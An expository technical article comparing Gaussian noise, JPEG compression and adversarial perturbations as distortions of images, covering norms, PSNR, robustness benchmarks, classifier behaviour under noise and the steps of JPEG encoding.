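# How adversarial perturbations differ from lossy compression and Gaussian noise as distortions of images

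## Images as vectors and the three distortions

A distortion of a digital image is any change to its pixel values. Research on image recognition often deals with three kinds. Gaussian noise adds a separate random number to each pixel value, roughly as a camera sensor does in poor light. Lossy compression, such as JPEG, makes a file smaller by permanently discarding detail. An adversarial perturbation is a change computed to make an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories such as "cat" or "truck", give a wrong answer.

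All three distortions can be too slight for a person to notice. An ordinary neural network classifier changes few of its answers under faint noise or light compression, but changes nearly all of them under an adversarial perturbation of about the same size. Comparing the sizes of distortions takes a little geometry.

### Images, classifiers and perturbations

A colour photograph is stored as a grid of pixels with three numbers each, for red, green and blue. Listing these numbers in a fixed order turns the grid into a vector. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes files that store each 32 × 32 image as 1,024 red values, then 1,024 green, then 1,024 blue, making 3,072 in all. Many larger classifiers take images of 224 × 224 pixels, which gives 3 × 224 × 224 = 150,528 numbers. The raw values run from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide them by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1. Each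 224 × 224 image is then a point in a space of 150,528 dimensions, and images with similar numbers in the same positions lie close together.

A classifier is a function f that takes such a vector and returns one label from a fixed list. A neural network computes a score for every label and returns the label with the highest score. The function divides the space of images into regions, one for each label, and the decision boundary is the border between them. For example, a classifier for two-pixel images might return "bright" when the two values add up to more than 1 and "dark" otherwise. Its decision boundary is the line x₁ + x₂ = 1. The boundary of a real network is defined the same way, but it is a surface in a space of thousands of dimensions.

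A perturbation δ = x′ − x is the difference between the altered image x′ and the original x. It is also a vector, with one entry for the change in each pixel value. Noise and adversarial changes fit this definition directly because they are added to the image. Compression is not applied by addition, but Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016), in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, treat it the same way, subtracting the image before compression from the image after it. They also note that nearly every image-classification dataset consists of JPEG files. The "original" in most experiments therefore already contains some compression error, and δ measures only the change made after that.

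### Measuring the size of a change

A norm measures a vector's size, and two norms matter most for images. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²), which is the straight-line distance between the original and distorted images. The L∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any pixel value. Suppose a grey image has four pixels with values 100, 120, 140 and 160, and a distortion changes them to 103, 120, 136 and 160. Then δ = (3, 0, −4, 0), the L2 norm is √(9 + 16) = 5, and the L∞ norm is 4.

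Engineers who work on compression prefer the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, which they express in decibels. It starts from the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared changes, and compares it with the largest value a pixel can take:

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(255² / MSE)

In the four-pixel example, the mean squared error is 25/4 = 6.25 and the PSNR is about 40.2 dB. A higher PSNR means the image is closer to the original, and compressed photographs typically fall between 30 and 50 dB. For images with the same number of pixels, PSNR and L2 can each be calculated from the other, but neither determines L∞.

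Two distortions of a full-sized image can have nearly the same L2 norm and PSNR but very different L∞ norms. On the 0-to-1 scale, shifting all 150,528 values by 8 levels out of 255 gives an L∞ norm of 8/255, or 0.031, an L2 norm of about 12.2, and a PSNR of 30.1 dB. Changing only 148 values from 0 to 1 instead gives practically the same L2 norm and PSNR, but an L∞ norm of 1. The L2 norm also grows with the number of pixels, so an L2 figure means little without the image size. The same 8-level shift on a 32 × 32 image has an L2 norm of only 1.74.

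None of these measures depends on where in the image the changes fall. Dziugaite and colleagues used this in a control experiment, where they randomly shuffled the entries of the error vector from JPEG compression and added the shuffled vector to the image instead. Shuffling leaves every norm and the PSNR unchanged, but the shuffled error affected the network quite differently from the original.

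### The datasets

Most of the evidence comes from a few collections of images. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels, 6,000 for each of ten classes. ImageNet had 14,197,122 labelled images by August 2014 (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*), and its standard benchmark uses 1,000 object categories. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*) made ImageNet-C by applying 15 kinds of non-adversarial distortion, each at five severities, to ImageNet's validation images. They also made a smaller counterpart, CIFAR-10-C.

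Gaussian noise and JPEG compression are both among the 15 common corruptions in ImageNet-C, but they overlap there because all the images, including the noisy ones, were saved as lightly compressed JPEGs. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) found that scores on ImageNet-C are saturating. They argue that recent models are trained on hundreds of millions of images scraped from the web, many of which already contain blur and JPEG artefacts. A high score may therefore reflect familiarity with the distortion more than a general ability to cope with new ones.

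### Three questions about a distortion

The origin of each distortion comes out in the answers to three questions.

| Distortion | Is the change random? | Does it depend on the image? | Does it depend on the classifier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Yes, a fresh draw for every pixel value | No | No |
| JPEG error | No, the same image and settings give the same error | Yes | No |
| Adversarial perturbation | No, a search selects it (though the search may start at a random point) | Yes, as a rule | Yes, on the target or on a stand-in for it |

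JPEG rounds off detail block by block, so the picture and the quality setting together fix the error completely. Gaussian noise has the opposite character: the same δ could land on any picture. (Strictly, software then clips values that fall below 0 or above 1, which introduces a slight dependence on the image.)

The last column matters most in practice. Anyone can generate a noisy or compressed test set once, publish it, and run every future classifier on it, which is how ImageNet-C works. An adversarial test needs new images for each classifier, because the distortion depends on the classifier. Hendrycks and Dietterich call the first kind of distortion "classifier-agnostic" and the second "classifier-tailored". The same idea appears in an early definition from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), in which adversarial examples come from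 "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations".

### Average-case and worst-case robustness

"Robust" means different things for the two kinds of distortion. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, define both meanings with a single object, the error set E, which contains every point in image space where the classifier's answer is wrong. They assume that the distortion leaves the true label alone, so that a noisy cat is still a cat. Let p be the distribution of clean images, q the distribution of distorted ones, and d(x, E) the distance from an image x to the nearest point of E. Then:

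- average-case robustness = P[x ∉ E] for x drawn from q
- worst-case robustness = P[d(x, E) > ε] for x drawn from p

Average-case robustness is the probability that a randomly distorted image falls outside the error set. Worst-case robustness is the probability that a clean image has no error within distance ε, the budget. Worst-case robustness therefore depends only on the distance from the clean image to the nearest error, while average-case robustness depends on how much of the error set the distortion hits.

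Average-case and worst-case robustness can differ widely. Suppose that for each of a thousand photographs, 1% of the noisy versions fall in E and the nearest point of E lies just inside the budget. Average-case robustness is then 99% and worst-case robustness is zero. Real networks come close to this. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, report that a standard CIFAR-10 network correctly classifies 94.78% of clean test images but 0% under attack with an L∞ budget of 8/255. Such a gap is possible only if harmful directions are rare. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial robustness in CNNs* (2026) includes this rarity in its definition of an attack, because if adversarial perturbations were common, a few samples of random noise would include one.

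If a random distortion never exceeds the budget, worst-case robustness can't be higher than average-case robustness, because the distortion can't move an image into E from farther than ε away. This guarantee doesn't apply to Gaussian noise at the strengths researchers usually test. On CIFAR-10, noise with σ = 0.1 has a typical L2 norm of 5.54, more than three times the largest L2 norm that an L∞ budget of 8/255 permits. Worst-case robustness within that budget and average-case robustness to that noise therefore describe different parts of the space, and neither determines the other.

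Whether a classifier is robust on a given image can also depend on the norm. The two-pixel classifier with its boundary at x₁ + x₂ = 1 labels an image with values 0.45 and 0.50 "dark", because they sum to 0.95. With an L∞ budget of 0.03, adding 0.03 to both values raises the sum to 1.01 and changes the label to "bright". With an L2 budget of 0.03, no perturbation can change the label, because the boundary is 0.035 away in straight-line distance. For this reason, the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) includes the norm and radius in the definition of an adversarial example.

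(The formula that Hendrycks and Dietterich print for adversarial robustness differs slightly. Taken literally, it looks for one perturbation that does the most harm across all images at once. The benchmarks estimate the per-image version above, in which every image gets its own.)

Average-case robustness is also easier to measure than worst-case robustness. It requires only a sample of distorted images and a count of how many the network misclassifies. Worst-case robustness requires the smallest perturbation that fools the network on each image, and there is no formula for finding it. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) explains that an attack algorithm finds a perturbation that works, but not necessarily the smallest one. Published robust accuracies based on attacks are therefore upper bounds, and a high one may come from a strong defence or a weak attack.

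### The comparison of 2013

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, which also compared adversarial images with noisy ones. They made the adversarial images by searching for the smallest L2 change that would produce a chosen wrong label. Most of their measurements use MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 28 × 28 = 784 grey pixels, each with a value from 0 to 1. They give the size of a change as its root mean square per pixel, which is the L2 norm divided by √784 = 28. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ therefore has a size of about σ.

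One figure in the paper compares adversarial changes with Gaussian noise on images of digits. Adversarial changes of average size 0.06 reduced a linear classifier's accuracy to 0%, and changes of 0.063 did the same to a small network with two hidden layers. Gaussian noise with σ = 1, about sixteen times as large, made the digits hard for a person to read, yet accuracy on them was 51%, with ten digits to choose from. Szegedy and colleagues do not name the classifier that reached 51%.

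Another experiment in the same paper, which matched the distortions in size, is more informative than that well-known picture. The researchers split the MNIST training images into two halves. They trained networks A and B, which have different designs, on one half and network C, which has the same design as A, on the other. The table shows the share of test digits that each network misclassified.

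| Change to the test digits | Average size | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Adversarial, computed for A | 0.062 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |
| Adversarial, computed for A, then enlarged | 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |

At a size of 0.06, noise lowers each network's accuracy by at most half a percentage point, while the adversarial change reduces network A's accuracy to zero. The other columns show that the effect depends only partly on the classifier. A perturbation computed for A affects C much less, since C saw none of A's training images, but when enlarged to 0.1 it still makes C misclassify 43% of the digits, compared with 2.7% for noise of that size. An attacker can therefore compute useful perturbations on a stand-in for the target network.

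These were small networks without the convolutional layers that image classifiers normally use, and the noise comparisons cover only MNIST. For AlexNet, a leading ImageNet network of the time, the paper reports only adversarial results. The average change over 64 examples was 0.0065, equivalent to a PSNR of about 44 dB, which is well within the usual range for a compressed photograph. The network labelled the altered pictures in the paper's illustration "ostrich". As a possible explanation, Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial images are extremely improbable yet lie close to virtually every test image, much as rational numbers lie close to every point on the number line. They left open the question of how often such images occur.

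## Uncorrelated Gaussian noise

Gaussian noise is the simplest of the three distortions to generate and to describe mathematically. A single number, the standard deviation σ, determines everything about it except the particular random draws.

### Making a noisy image

*ConwayNet* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which follows the ImageNet-C benchmark. For each pixel, software draws a separate random number for red, green and blue from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and adds it to that colour's value on a 0-to-1 scale. It then clips the results, setting anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1, and rounds them to the 256 levels an image file can hold. Because each colour gets its own draw, noise on a grey wall appears as coloured specks.

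Suppose three pixels have values 0.02, 0.50 and 0.97, and the noise drawn for them at σ = 0.08 is −0.05, +0.11 and +0.06. Adding the noise gives −0.03, 0.61 and 1.03, which clipping changes to 0, 0.61 and 1. The perturbation δ is therefore (−0.02, 0.11, 0.03), and only its middle entry equals the noise that was drawn.

Clipping matters most near black and white. On a black pixel it cancels every negative draw, so the noise can only brighten the pixel, by 0.4σ on average. This effect fades quickly as brightness increases. For typical noise, according to *Parametric Gaussian Noise Mixer (PGNM)* (2026), clipping affects half the draws at level 0 of 255 but only a few at level 7. When the noise is as strong as σ = 0.38, however, clipping alters about 19% of the draws even on a mid-grey pixel.

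### A flat spectrum and a predictable length

Before clipping, the entries of δ are independent and have mean zero. They are therefore uncorrelated, which means that the expected product of two different entries, E[δⱼδₖ], is zero. The expected square of each entry is σ². These two properties determine the pattern and size of the noise.

To see the pattern, treat one colour channel of N pixels as a sum of waves. Waves of low spatial frequency are broad gradients across the picture, and waves of high spatial frequency alternate from one pixel to the next. The Fourier transform gives the strength of the wave at frequency f as D(f) = Σⱼ δⱼwⱼ(f), where every wⱼ(f) is a complex number of absolute value 1. In the expected energy, all the products of different entries vanish:

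E|D(f)|² = Σⱼ σ²|wⱼ(f)|² = Nσ²

Uncorrelated Gaussian noise has the same expected energy at every spatial frequency. Engineers call such noise "white", by analogy with white light. Photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies, so as the noise gets stronger, it hides fine detail long before it hides large shapes.

For a given σ, the length of δ varies little between draws. If δ has d entries, its squared length has mean dσ² and standard deviation σ²√(2d). The ratio of the standard deviation to the mean is √(2/d), which shrinks as the image grows. For a 224 × 224 colour image, d is 150,528 and the ratio is under 0.4%, so nearly every draw has a length very close to σ√d.

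At σ = 0.08, the length of the noise vector is about 0.08 × 388 = 31.0, and it varies by only about 0.06 between draws. The mean squared error is 0.08² = 0.0064, which gives a PSNR of 10 log₁₀(1/0.0064), or about 22 dB, before clipping. A typical pixel value changes by about 20 levels out of 255, while the largest of the 150,528 changes is usually around 93 levels, an L∞ norm of about 0.37. The noisy versions of a photograph therefore lie in a thin shell around it. They are equally likely to lie in any direction, because the probability density of a draw depends only on its length.

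### Why "uncorrelated" matters

Two kinds of noise can have the same σ, PSNR and root-mean-square length but look quite different. *Blind Denoiser Selection Without Noise Identification* (2026) describes making correlated noise by blurring white noise and rescaling it to the original σ. Blurring turns the specks into blotches and moves the noise's energy to low frequencies, where the photograph's content is.

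Correlated noise is also harder to remove by averaging. If k noise values have variance σ² and each pair has correlation ρ, their average has variance (σ²/k)(1 + (k − 1)ρ). Averaging four uncorrelated values cuts the variance to 0.25σ², but with ρ = 0.5 it only falls to 0.625σ². Image classifiers average a lot over neighbouring pixels, which removes more of the noise when it is uncorrelated.

Noise from real cameras depends on the picture and is somewhat correlated. Random variation in the number of photons that arrive produces shot noise, which grows with brightness. The electronics add read noise, which does not grow with brightness. A widely used model, which *RAW-Domain Degradation Models for Realistic Smartphone Super-Resolution* (2026) adopts, therefore gives the noise at a pixel of brightness y a variance of β₁y + β₂. With β₁ = 0.01 and β₂ = 0.0001, the standard deviation is 0.01 on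 a black pixel and about 0.1 on a white one. *SNIC* (2025) criticises the plain Gaussian model as unrealistic because it leaves out this dependence on brightness.

Correlation starts in the sensor, where uneven readout can shift a whole row of pixels together. *Why Low-Light Cameras Go Color Blind* (2026) includes this effect, known as banding, in its noise model. Processing inside the camera adds more correlation. Most sensors record one colour at each pixel, and software estimates the other two from the neighbours, so an error in one reading spreads to several values. *sRGB Real Noise Modeling via Noise-Aware Sampling with Normalizing Flows* (2026) had to model correlations over a range of scales to imitate the noise in finished photographs.

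Uncorrelated Gaussian noise is an idealisation, closest to the read noise of an unprocessed image. In *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision*, Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2025) defend it partly by the central limit theorem, under which the sum of many small independent disturbances tends towards a normal distribution. This supports treating the noise at each pixel as normally distributed, but it doesn't show that the noise in neighbouring pixels is independent. A classifier that handles synthetic noise well may still do poorly on night photographs from a phone.

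### The noise levels in ImageNet-C

YAMLE, a software library that adapts the benchmark code of Hendrycks and Dietterich, lists the σ used at each of the five severity levels, for full-sized images and for images of 32 × 32 pixels. The lengths and PSNRs are calculated from the formulas above, without accounting for clipping.

| Severity | σ, full-sized images | Length at 224 × 224 | PSNR | σ, 32 × 32 images | Length | PSNR |
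|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 31.0 | 21.9 dB | 0.04 | 2.2 | 28.0 dB |
| 2 | 0.12 | 46.6 | 18.4 dB | 0.06 | 3.3 | 24.4 dB |
| 3 | 0.18 | 69.8 | 14.9 dB | 0.08 | 4.4 | 21.9 dB |
| 4 | 0.26 | 100.9 | 11.7 dB | 0.09 | 5.0 | 20.9 dB |
| 5 | 0.38 | 147.4 | 8.4 dB | 0.10 | 5.5 | 20.0 dB |

The same severity number means a different amount of noise for each image size. A σ of 0.08 is the mildest setting for full-sized images and the middle one for small images. Even the weakest noise in the table is strong enough to give a lower PSNR than the 30 to 50 dB of a typical compressed photograph.

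The table overstates the length of the strongest noise. *Benchmark Generation Framework with Customizable Distortions for Image Classifier Robustness* (2023) gives a mean L2 norm of 99.3 for ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise at severity 5, well below the table's 147. Clipping explains at least part of the gap, and saving the noisy images as JPEGs may explain some of the rest.

At severity 5, the picture may also no longer show what its label says. *SwordBench* (2026) left out that level because the object was often no longer visible. It found that Gaussian noise noticeably lowered the accuracy of CLIP, a model trained on images paired with captions, from severity 3 upwards.

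### How noise passes through a network

Networks with similar accuracy on clean images can differ a good deal under noise. To find out why, Kim and colleagues tested 1,174 pretrained models from a public library on ImageNet images, with and without noise of σ between 0.2 and 0.44. They ranked the models by accuracy in each condition and looked for design features associated with a higher rank under noise than on clean images. Four stood out: a larger kernel in the first layer, a smaller input image, average pooling rather than max pooling, and ordinary supervised training rather than CLIP's.

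The kernel is the small window of pixels that the first layer combines into each of its outputs. In a vision transformer, which cuts the image into square patches, the kernel is the patch. The table gives one comparison for each of the four features. The figures for pooling come from a separate experiment that used weaker noise and a convolutional network, ResNet-50, trained on photographs of aircraft.

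| Change in design | Network | Accuracy under noise, before and after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 16-pixel patches to 32-pixel patches | ViT-Base | 62.2% → 58.4% |
| 384 × 384 input to 224 × 224 input | ViT-Tiny | 30.5% → 40.3% |
| Max pooling to average pooling | ResNet-50 | 27.3% → 43.1% |
| CLIP training to supervised training | ViT-Base | 67.9% → 74.5% |

The patch-size row is evidence against larger patches, although it contains the study's largest improvement in rank. Under noise, the model with 32-pixel patches rose 506 places, from 1,075th to 569th, while the model with 16-pixel patches rose only 375. But the 32-pixel model was less accurate both with and without noise, and both models lost about 17 percentage points of accuracy. In all seven such pairs in the paper's main table, the model with smaller patches is more accurate under noise. Controlled experiments provide better support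 for large kernels. Kim and colleagues trained versions of ResNet-50 that differed in kernel size, and larger kernels improved accuracy on noisy images.

The evidence on input size is more convincing. In all twelve pairs in the same table, the larger input has higher clean accuracy, but in nine of them the smaller input does better under noise.

Kim and colleagues attribute both patterns to averaging. If a layer takes the plain average of a k × k block, independent errors partly cancel, and the noise energy in each output falls to 1/k² of the original. Shrinking a noisy image from 384 to 224 pixels a side, with proper smoothing, leaves about 34% of the noise energy per pixel. Smoothing removes less of the image than of the noise because much of the image's energy is at low frequencies. The proof assumes a first layer that smooths, and a kernel that picks out fine edges would not give the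 same protection.

Pooling layers replace a small group of values with one number. Average pooling outputs the mean of k values, so the noise doesn't bias the output and its variance falls to σ²/k. Max pooling outputs the largest value, which tends to be one that the noise has increased. If the four values in a 2 × 2 window are equal before the noise, average pooling has a mean squared error of 0.25σ², while max pooling overshoots by 1.03σ on average and has a mean squared error of 1.55σ². With 36 equal values, the average overshoot grows to 2.12σ and the mean squared error of average pooling shrinks to 0.028σ². The mean squared error of max pooling falls to σ² when one value is far above the others, because the output is then that value plus its own noise.

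The benefit depends on the task. Replacing max pooling with average pooling near the input of ResNet-50 raised accuracy under noise by about 16 points on aircraft and 7.5 on pets, but by less than one point on birds, which is within the variation between training runs.

Kim and colleagues attribute CLIP's sensitivity to Gaussian noise to its preprocessing. Before an image enters a network, software subtracts a fixed mean from each colour channel and divides by a fixed standard deviation. CLIP's standard deviations are about 0.27, compared with 0.5 for many supervised transformers. Dividing by a smaller number enlarges every perturbation, which raises the theoretical limit on the network's response by a factor of up to 1.91. When the researchers fine-tuned one CLIP model on pet photographs with a standard deviation of 0.5, its accuracy under noise rose by 21.6 points, from 54.0% to 75.6%.

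The constants are unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. Dividing by a smaller number enlarges the image and the noise equally, so their ratio stays the same. In the same experiment, a supervised transformer with CLIP's constants still reached 88.2% under noise, compared with 75.6% for the corrected CLIP model, so how the networks were trained evidently matters too.

### People and networks

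*A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance* (Dodge and Karam, 2017) found that people recognised noisy pictures far more accurately than neural networks did, even networks fine-tuned on noisy images. Fifteen people, who had example pictures to refer to, and three networks sorted photographs of dogs into ten breeds. The noise ranged from σ = 40 to σ = 200 on the 0-to-255 scale, or about 0.16 to 0.78 on a 0-to-1 scale. People averaged 92.9% on clean images, roughly the same as the networks. At high noise levels, the networks that had not been fine-tuned on noisy images put most pictures into one or two breeds. In preliminary tests, people were still highly accurate at σ = 100, which is slightly more noise than severity 5 of ImageNet-C, so severity 5 noise does not necessarily destroy the information needed to recognise an object.

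The gap between people and networks depended partly on the task. In a second experiment in *Can the early human visual system compete with Deep Neural Networks?*, Dodge and Karam (2017) showed eight people pictures of easily distinguished animals for a tenth of a second each. Networks fine-tuned on noise came close to human accuracy at most noise levels and fell behind only at the highest. The networks may also have done worse in the dog experiment because they had only 250 training photographs for learning to tell similar breeds apart.

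These results are now out of date. In Li and colleagues' 2025 tests for LAION-C, the best models matched or slightly beat the best human participants on unfamiliar distortions, and typically beat them when the distortion hid parts of the image or altered its brightness. LAION-C uses its own synthetic distortions rather than Gaussian noise, so it does not directly repeat the 2017 comparison. Networks have also improved under Gaussian noise. The strongest transformer in Kim and colleagues' main table identified 77.5% of ImageNet pictures at σ between 0.2 and 0.44, choosing among 1,000 categories, whereas Dodge and Karam used ten.

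### Training on noise

The obvious remedy is to add noise to the training images, and against noise itself it works well. Ford and colleagues trained an ImageNet network with noise of σ up to 0.4, and its average accuracy across the five severities of Gaussian noise rose from 40.3% to 67.5%, measured before any JPEG compression. (The effect on other distortions is less uniform.)

Networks still make errors under noise even after training on it. On CIFAR-10, Ford and colleagues trained a network with noise at σ = 0.15 until it classified 99.9% of the noisy training images correctly. Its accuracy on test images with the same kind of noise was 77.5%, while a network trained and tested on clean images reached 95%. The training software drew fresh noise each time it used an image, so the network could not have scored 99.9% by memorising noise patterns. It had learned to recognise the training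 images through the noise, but much of that ability did not extend to new images.

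## Lossy compression

Lossy compression mostly removes detail from an image, whereas Gaussian noise adds something that was never in it. The error δ from compression is therefore the missing detail with its sign reversed, plus some artifacts of the method. JPEG, which dates from 1992, is the most widely used method.

### The steps of JPEG

Most JPEG encoders first convert each pixel's red, green and blue values into one brightness value, Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B, and two colour values, Cb and Cr, which are scaled versions of B − Y and R − Y. Rounding these to whole numbers loses a little precision. The standard, ITU's *Digital Compression and Coding of Continuous-Tone Still Images* (1992), leaves the choice of colour space to the application, but most use this one because people see fine detail in brightness better than in colour.

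Most encoders then keep only one Cb and one Cr value for each 2 × 2 square of pixels. This subsampling is the default in the Independent JPEG Group's software (Lane, 1998, source file *jcparam.c*). It reduces the numbers needed for four pixels from twelve to six, and no decoder can recover the colour differences within the square.

Next, the encoder cuts each of the three channels into blocks of 8 × 8 values and subtracts 128 from every value. The discrete cosine transform (DCT) then rewrites each block as a sum of 64 fixed wave patterns. The amount of the pattern with horizontal frequency u and vertical frequency v is its coefficient:

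S_vu = ¼ C_u C_v Σₓ Σ_y s_yx cos[(2x + 1)uπ/16] cos[(2y + 1)vπ/16]

Here s_yx is the value in row y and column x, both sums run from 0 to 7, and C is 1/√2 for a frequency of zero and 1 otherwise. When u and v are both zero, the pattern is flat and its coefficient is eight times the block's average. The transform turns 64 numbers into 64 others and is reversible, so it loses no information apart from tiny arithmetic errors.

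Most of the loss comes in the next stage, quantisation. The encoder divides each coefficient by a number called the step, taken from an 8 × 8 quantisation table, and rounds the result to the nearest integer. Many high-frequency coefficients in a photograph are small enough to become zero. The encoder then stores the integers using a lossless code, in which long runs of zeros take up little space.

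To display the picture, a decoder multiplies each integer by its step, reverses the DCT and adds 128. It clips values to the range 0 to 255, spreads the colour values back over their 2 × 2 squares and converts the result to red, green and blue. The final rounding and clipping add small errors.

### Rounding by hand

The table follows four coefficients through quantisation with a step of 16.

| Coefficient | Divided by 16 | Rounded | Multiplied by 16 | Error |
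|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 2.31 | 2 | 32 | −5 |
| 6 | 0.38 | 0 | 0 | −6 |
| 39.9 | 2.49 | 2 | 32 | −7.9 |
| 40.1 | 2.51 | 3 | 48 | +7.9 |

Every coefficient between 24 and 40 becomes 32 after compression, so a small change to a coefficient usually has no effect on the decoded picture. The last two rows are the exception, because their coefficients differ by only 0.2 before compression but by 16 afterwards.

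Such jumps are rare. If a coefficient is equally likely to lie anywhere between two multiples of 16, a change of 0.2 carries it across a rounding threshold with probability 0.2/16, or 1.25%. Rounding therefore erases 98.75% of these changes and enlarges the rest from 0.2 to 16, so the average size of the change is still 0.2. High-frequency coefficients are not spread evenly like this. They cluster near zero, while the nearest thresholds are at −8 and +8, so rounding almost always erases small changes to them. This is one reason researchers have tried compression as a defence against adversarial perturbations.

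### The quality setting

The standard prescribes no default quantisation table. Its annex, ISO/IEC's *Examples and guidelines* (1993), provides two sample tables, one for brightness and one for colour, derived from experiments on what people can see. According to the annex, these tables may not suit every application. Lane's software uses them and scales them according to a quality setting q between 1 and 100. It multiplies every entry by 5000/q per cent if q is below 50, and by 200 − 2q per cent otherwise. It then rounds the entries to whole numbers and keeps them between 1 and 255.

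| Quality | Scaling | Step for the block's average coefficient | Resulting jump in average brightness | Largest brightness step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 500% | 80 | 10 levels | 255 |
| 25 | 200% | 32 | 4 levels | 242 |
| 50 | 100% | 16 | 2 levels | 121 |
| 75 (default) | 50% | 8 | 1 level | 61 |
| 90 | 20% | 3 | 0.4 levels | 24 |
| 100 | 0%, raised to the minimum | 1 | 0.1 levels | 1 |

Software with different quantization tables can produce different errors at the same JPEG quality setting, which is not a percentage of anything in the picture. Reporting only "JPEG at quality 50" therefore does not fully specify the distortion in an experiment.

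### The size and pattern of the error

Rounding moves a number by at most one half. Multiplying back by the step Q turns this into an error of at most Q/2 in the coefficient, or 8 for a step of 16. The error also cannot exceed the coefficient itself. A coefficient smaller than Q/2 becomes zero, which makes the error equal to its size, and a larger one has an error of at most Q/2, which is smaller than the coefficient. So for every coefficient S:

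|error| ≤ min(|S|, Q/2)

The DCT preserves squared length, so the squared pixel errors in a block have the same sum as the squared coefficient errors, before the decoder's final rounding and clipping. If all 64 brightness coefficients at quality 50 had the largest possible error, the root-mean-square pixel error would be 33.5 levels, a PSNR of 17.6 dB. Photographs normally have much smaller errors, because most of their coefficients are much smaller than half a quantization step.

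The error from JPEG compression depends on the picture. A block of uniform mid-grey at level 128 has 64 zero coefficients and survives without error. A block of grass has many moderate coefficients at high frequencies, where the quantization steps are largest, so it loses much of its texture. Gaussian noise with a given σ would add an error of the same typical size to both blocks.

The error is also correlated from pixel to pixel, because a coefficient's wave pattern covers the whole block. If the coefficient of 37 in the worked example is the block's average coefficient, its error of −5 darkens all 64 pixels by 5/8 of a level. If the coefficient of 6 belongs to the lowest horizontal frequency, losing it changes the eight pixels in every row by −1.04, −0.88, −0.59, −0.21, +0.21, +0.59, +0.88 and +1.04, so neighbouring pixels mostly change in the same direction.

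The same conclusion holds when many coefficients are wrong at once. Let φ_vu(p) be the value of a wave pattern at pixel p, scaled so that its squares sum to 1 over the block. If the coefficient errors are uncorrelated and have variances V_vu, the covariance between the errors at pixels p and q is

Σ V_vu φ_vu(p) φ_vu(q)

This sum is zero for every pair of different pixels only if all 64 variances are equal. In practice they are unequal, because JPEG's quantization steps and a photograph's coefficients both differ between frequencies. JPEG error is closest to white noise at quality 100, where every step is 1. In a highly detailed block, the rounding error in brightness then resembles uncorrelated noise with a standard deviation of about 0.29 levels.

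Adding Gaussian noise to an image a second time makes it noisier, but saving a JPEG a second time with the same settings and block positions changes very little, because nearly all the coefficients are already multiples of their quantization steps.

### Visible artefacts

Blocking is the appearance of square edges on the 8 × 8 grid. It occurs because the encoder rounds each block separately. For example, two adjacent blocks in a smooth sky might have average brightness 132.9 and 133.1. After 128 is subtracted, their average coefficients are 39.2 and 40.8. At quality 10 the step is 80, so the first rounds to 0 and the second to 80. The decoded blocks average 128 and 138, so a difference of 0.2 levels has become a visible edge. Blocking is most visible in flat areas, which have no texture to hide it.

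Ringing is a set of faint ripples beside a sharp outline. An outline is a sum of many waves that reinforce each other at the edge and cancel elsewhere. When rounding removes or alters some of these waves, the rest no longer cancel, and ripples spread across the block.

Colour bleeding, where the red of a sign leaks into the white wall beside it, starts with subsampling, because pixels on both sides of an outline may share one colour value. Quantisation makes it worse. In the sample table for colour, 51 of the 64 steps are 99, so little fine colour detail survives at quality 50. With 2 × 2 subsampling, each colour block also covers 16 × 16 pixels of the picture, so its errors can spread further.

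Aydemir, Temizel and Taşkaya Temizel (2018), in *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples*, show the same picture compressed to PSNRs between 23 and 31 dB, with blocking that gets worse as compression increases. They note that the block borders fall at the same pixels in every image, and they expect this to hurt classification by making different images more alike. Their experiments do not isolate that effect. The newer JPEG2000 format avoids block borders because it applies a wavelet transform without first dividing the picture into blocks.

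### Compression for networks, and compression by networks

JPEG compression with the standard's sample quantization tables discards the detail people are least likely to notice, but a classifier may rely on that detail. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained and tested ImageNet networks on images filtered to keep only high frequencies. The networks reached about 50% accuracy using detail that people could barely see.

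An encoder can instead allocate its bits to the details a neural network uses. *Learned JPEG Compression for DNN Vision* (2026) introduces J4D, a version of JPEG adapted to neural networks. In the paper's ImageNet examples, images compressed with J4D keep more of their edges, or stand out better from the background, than images compressed with default JPEG to the same number of bits. MobileNetV2, a small network, classifies the J4D versions correctly but misclassifies the default ones. These few selected examples are weak evidence, but the paper also reports consistent gains across three datasets and several networks, including networks that outline objects instead of naming them. How much compression harms a classifier therefore depends on which details the encoder discards, as well as on how much detail it discards.

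Learned codecs depart further from JPEG. A codec is an encoder and its matching decoder, and in a learned codec both use neural networks. The encoder turns the picture into a compact set of numbers, then rounds and stores them, and the decoder rebuilds a picture from them. The decoder has learned from many images what pictures usually look like. If it is a generative model, it can fill a region that has lost its texture with plausible new texture. JPEG at a very low bit rate would leave a blurred patch with square edges, while a learned codec may produce crisp grass with blades that were never in the scene.

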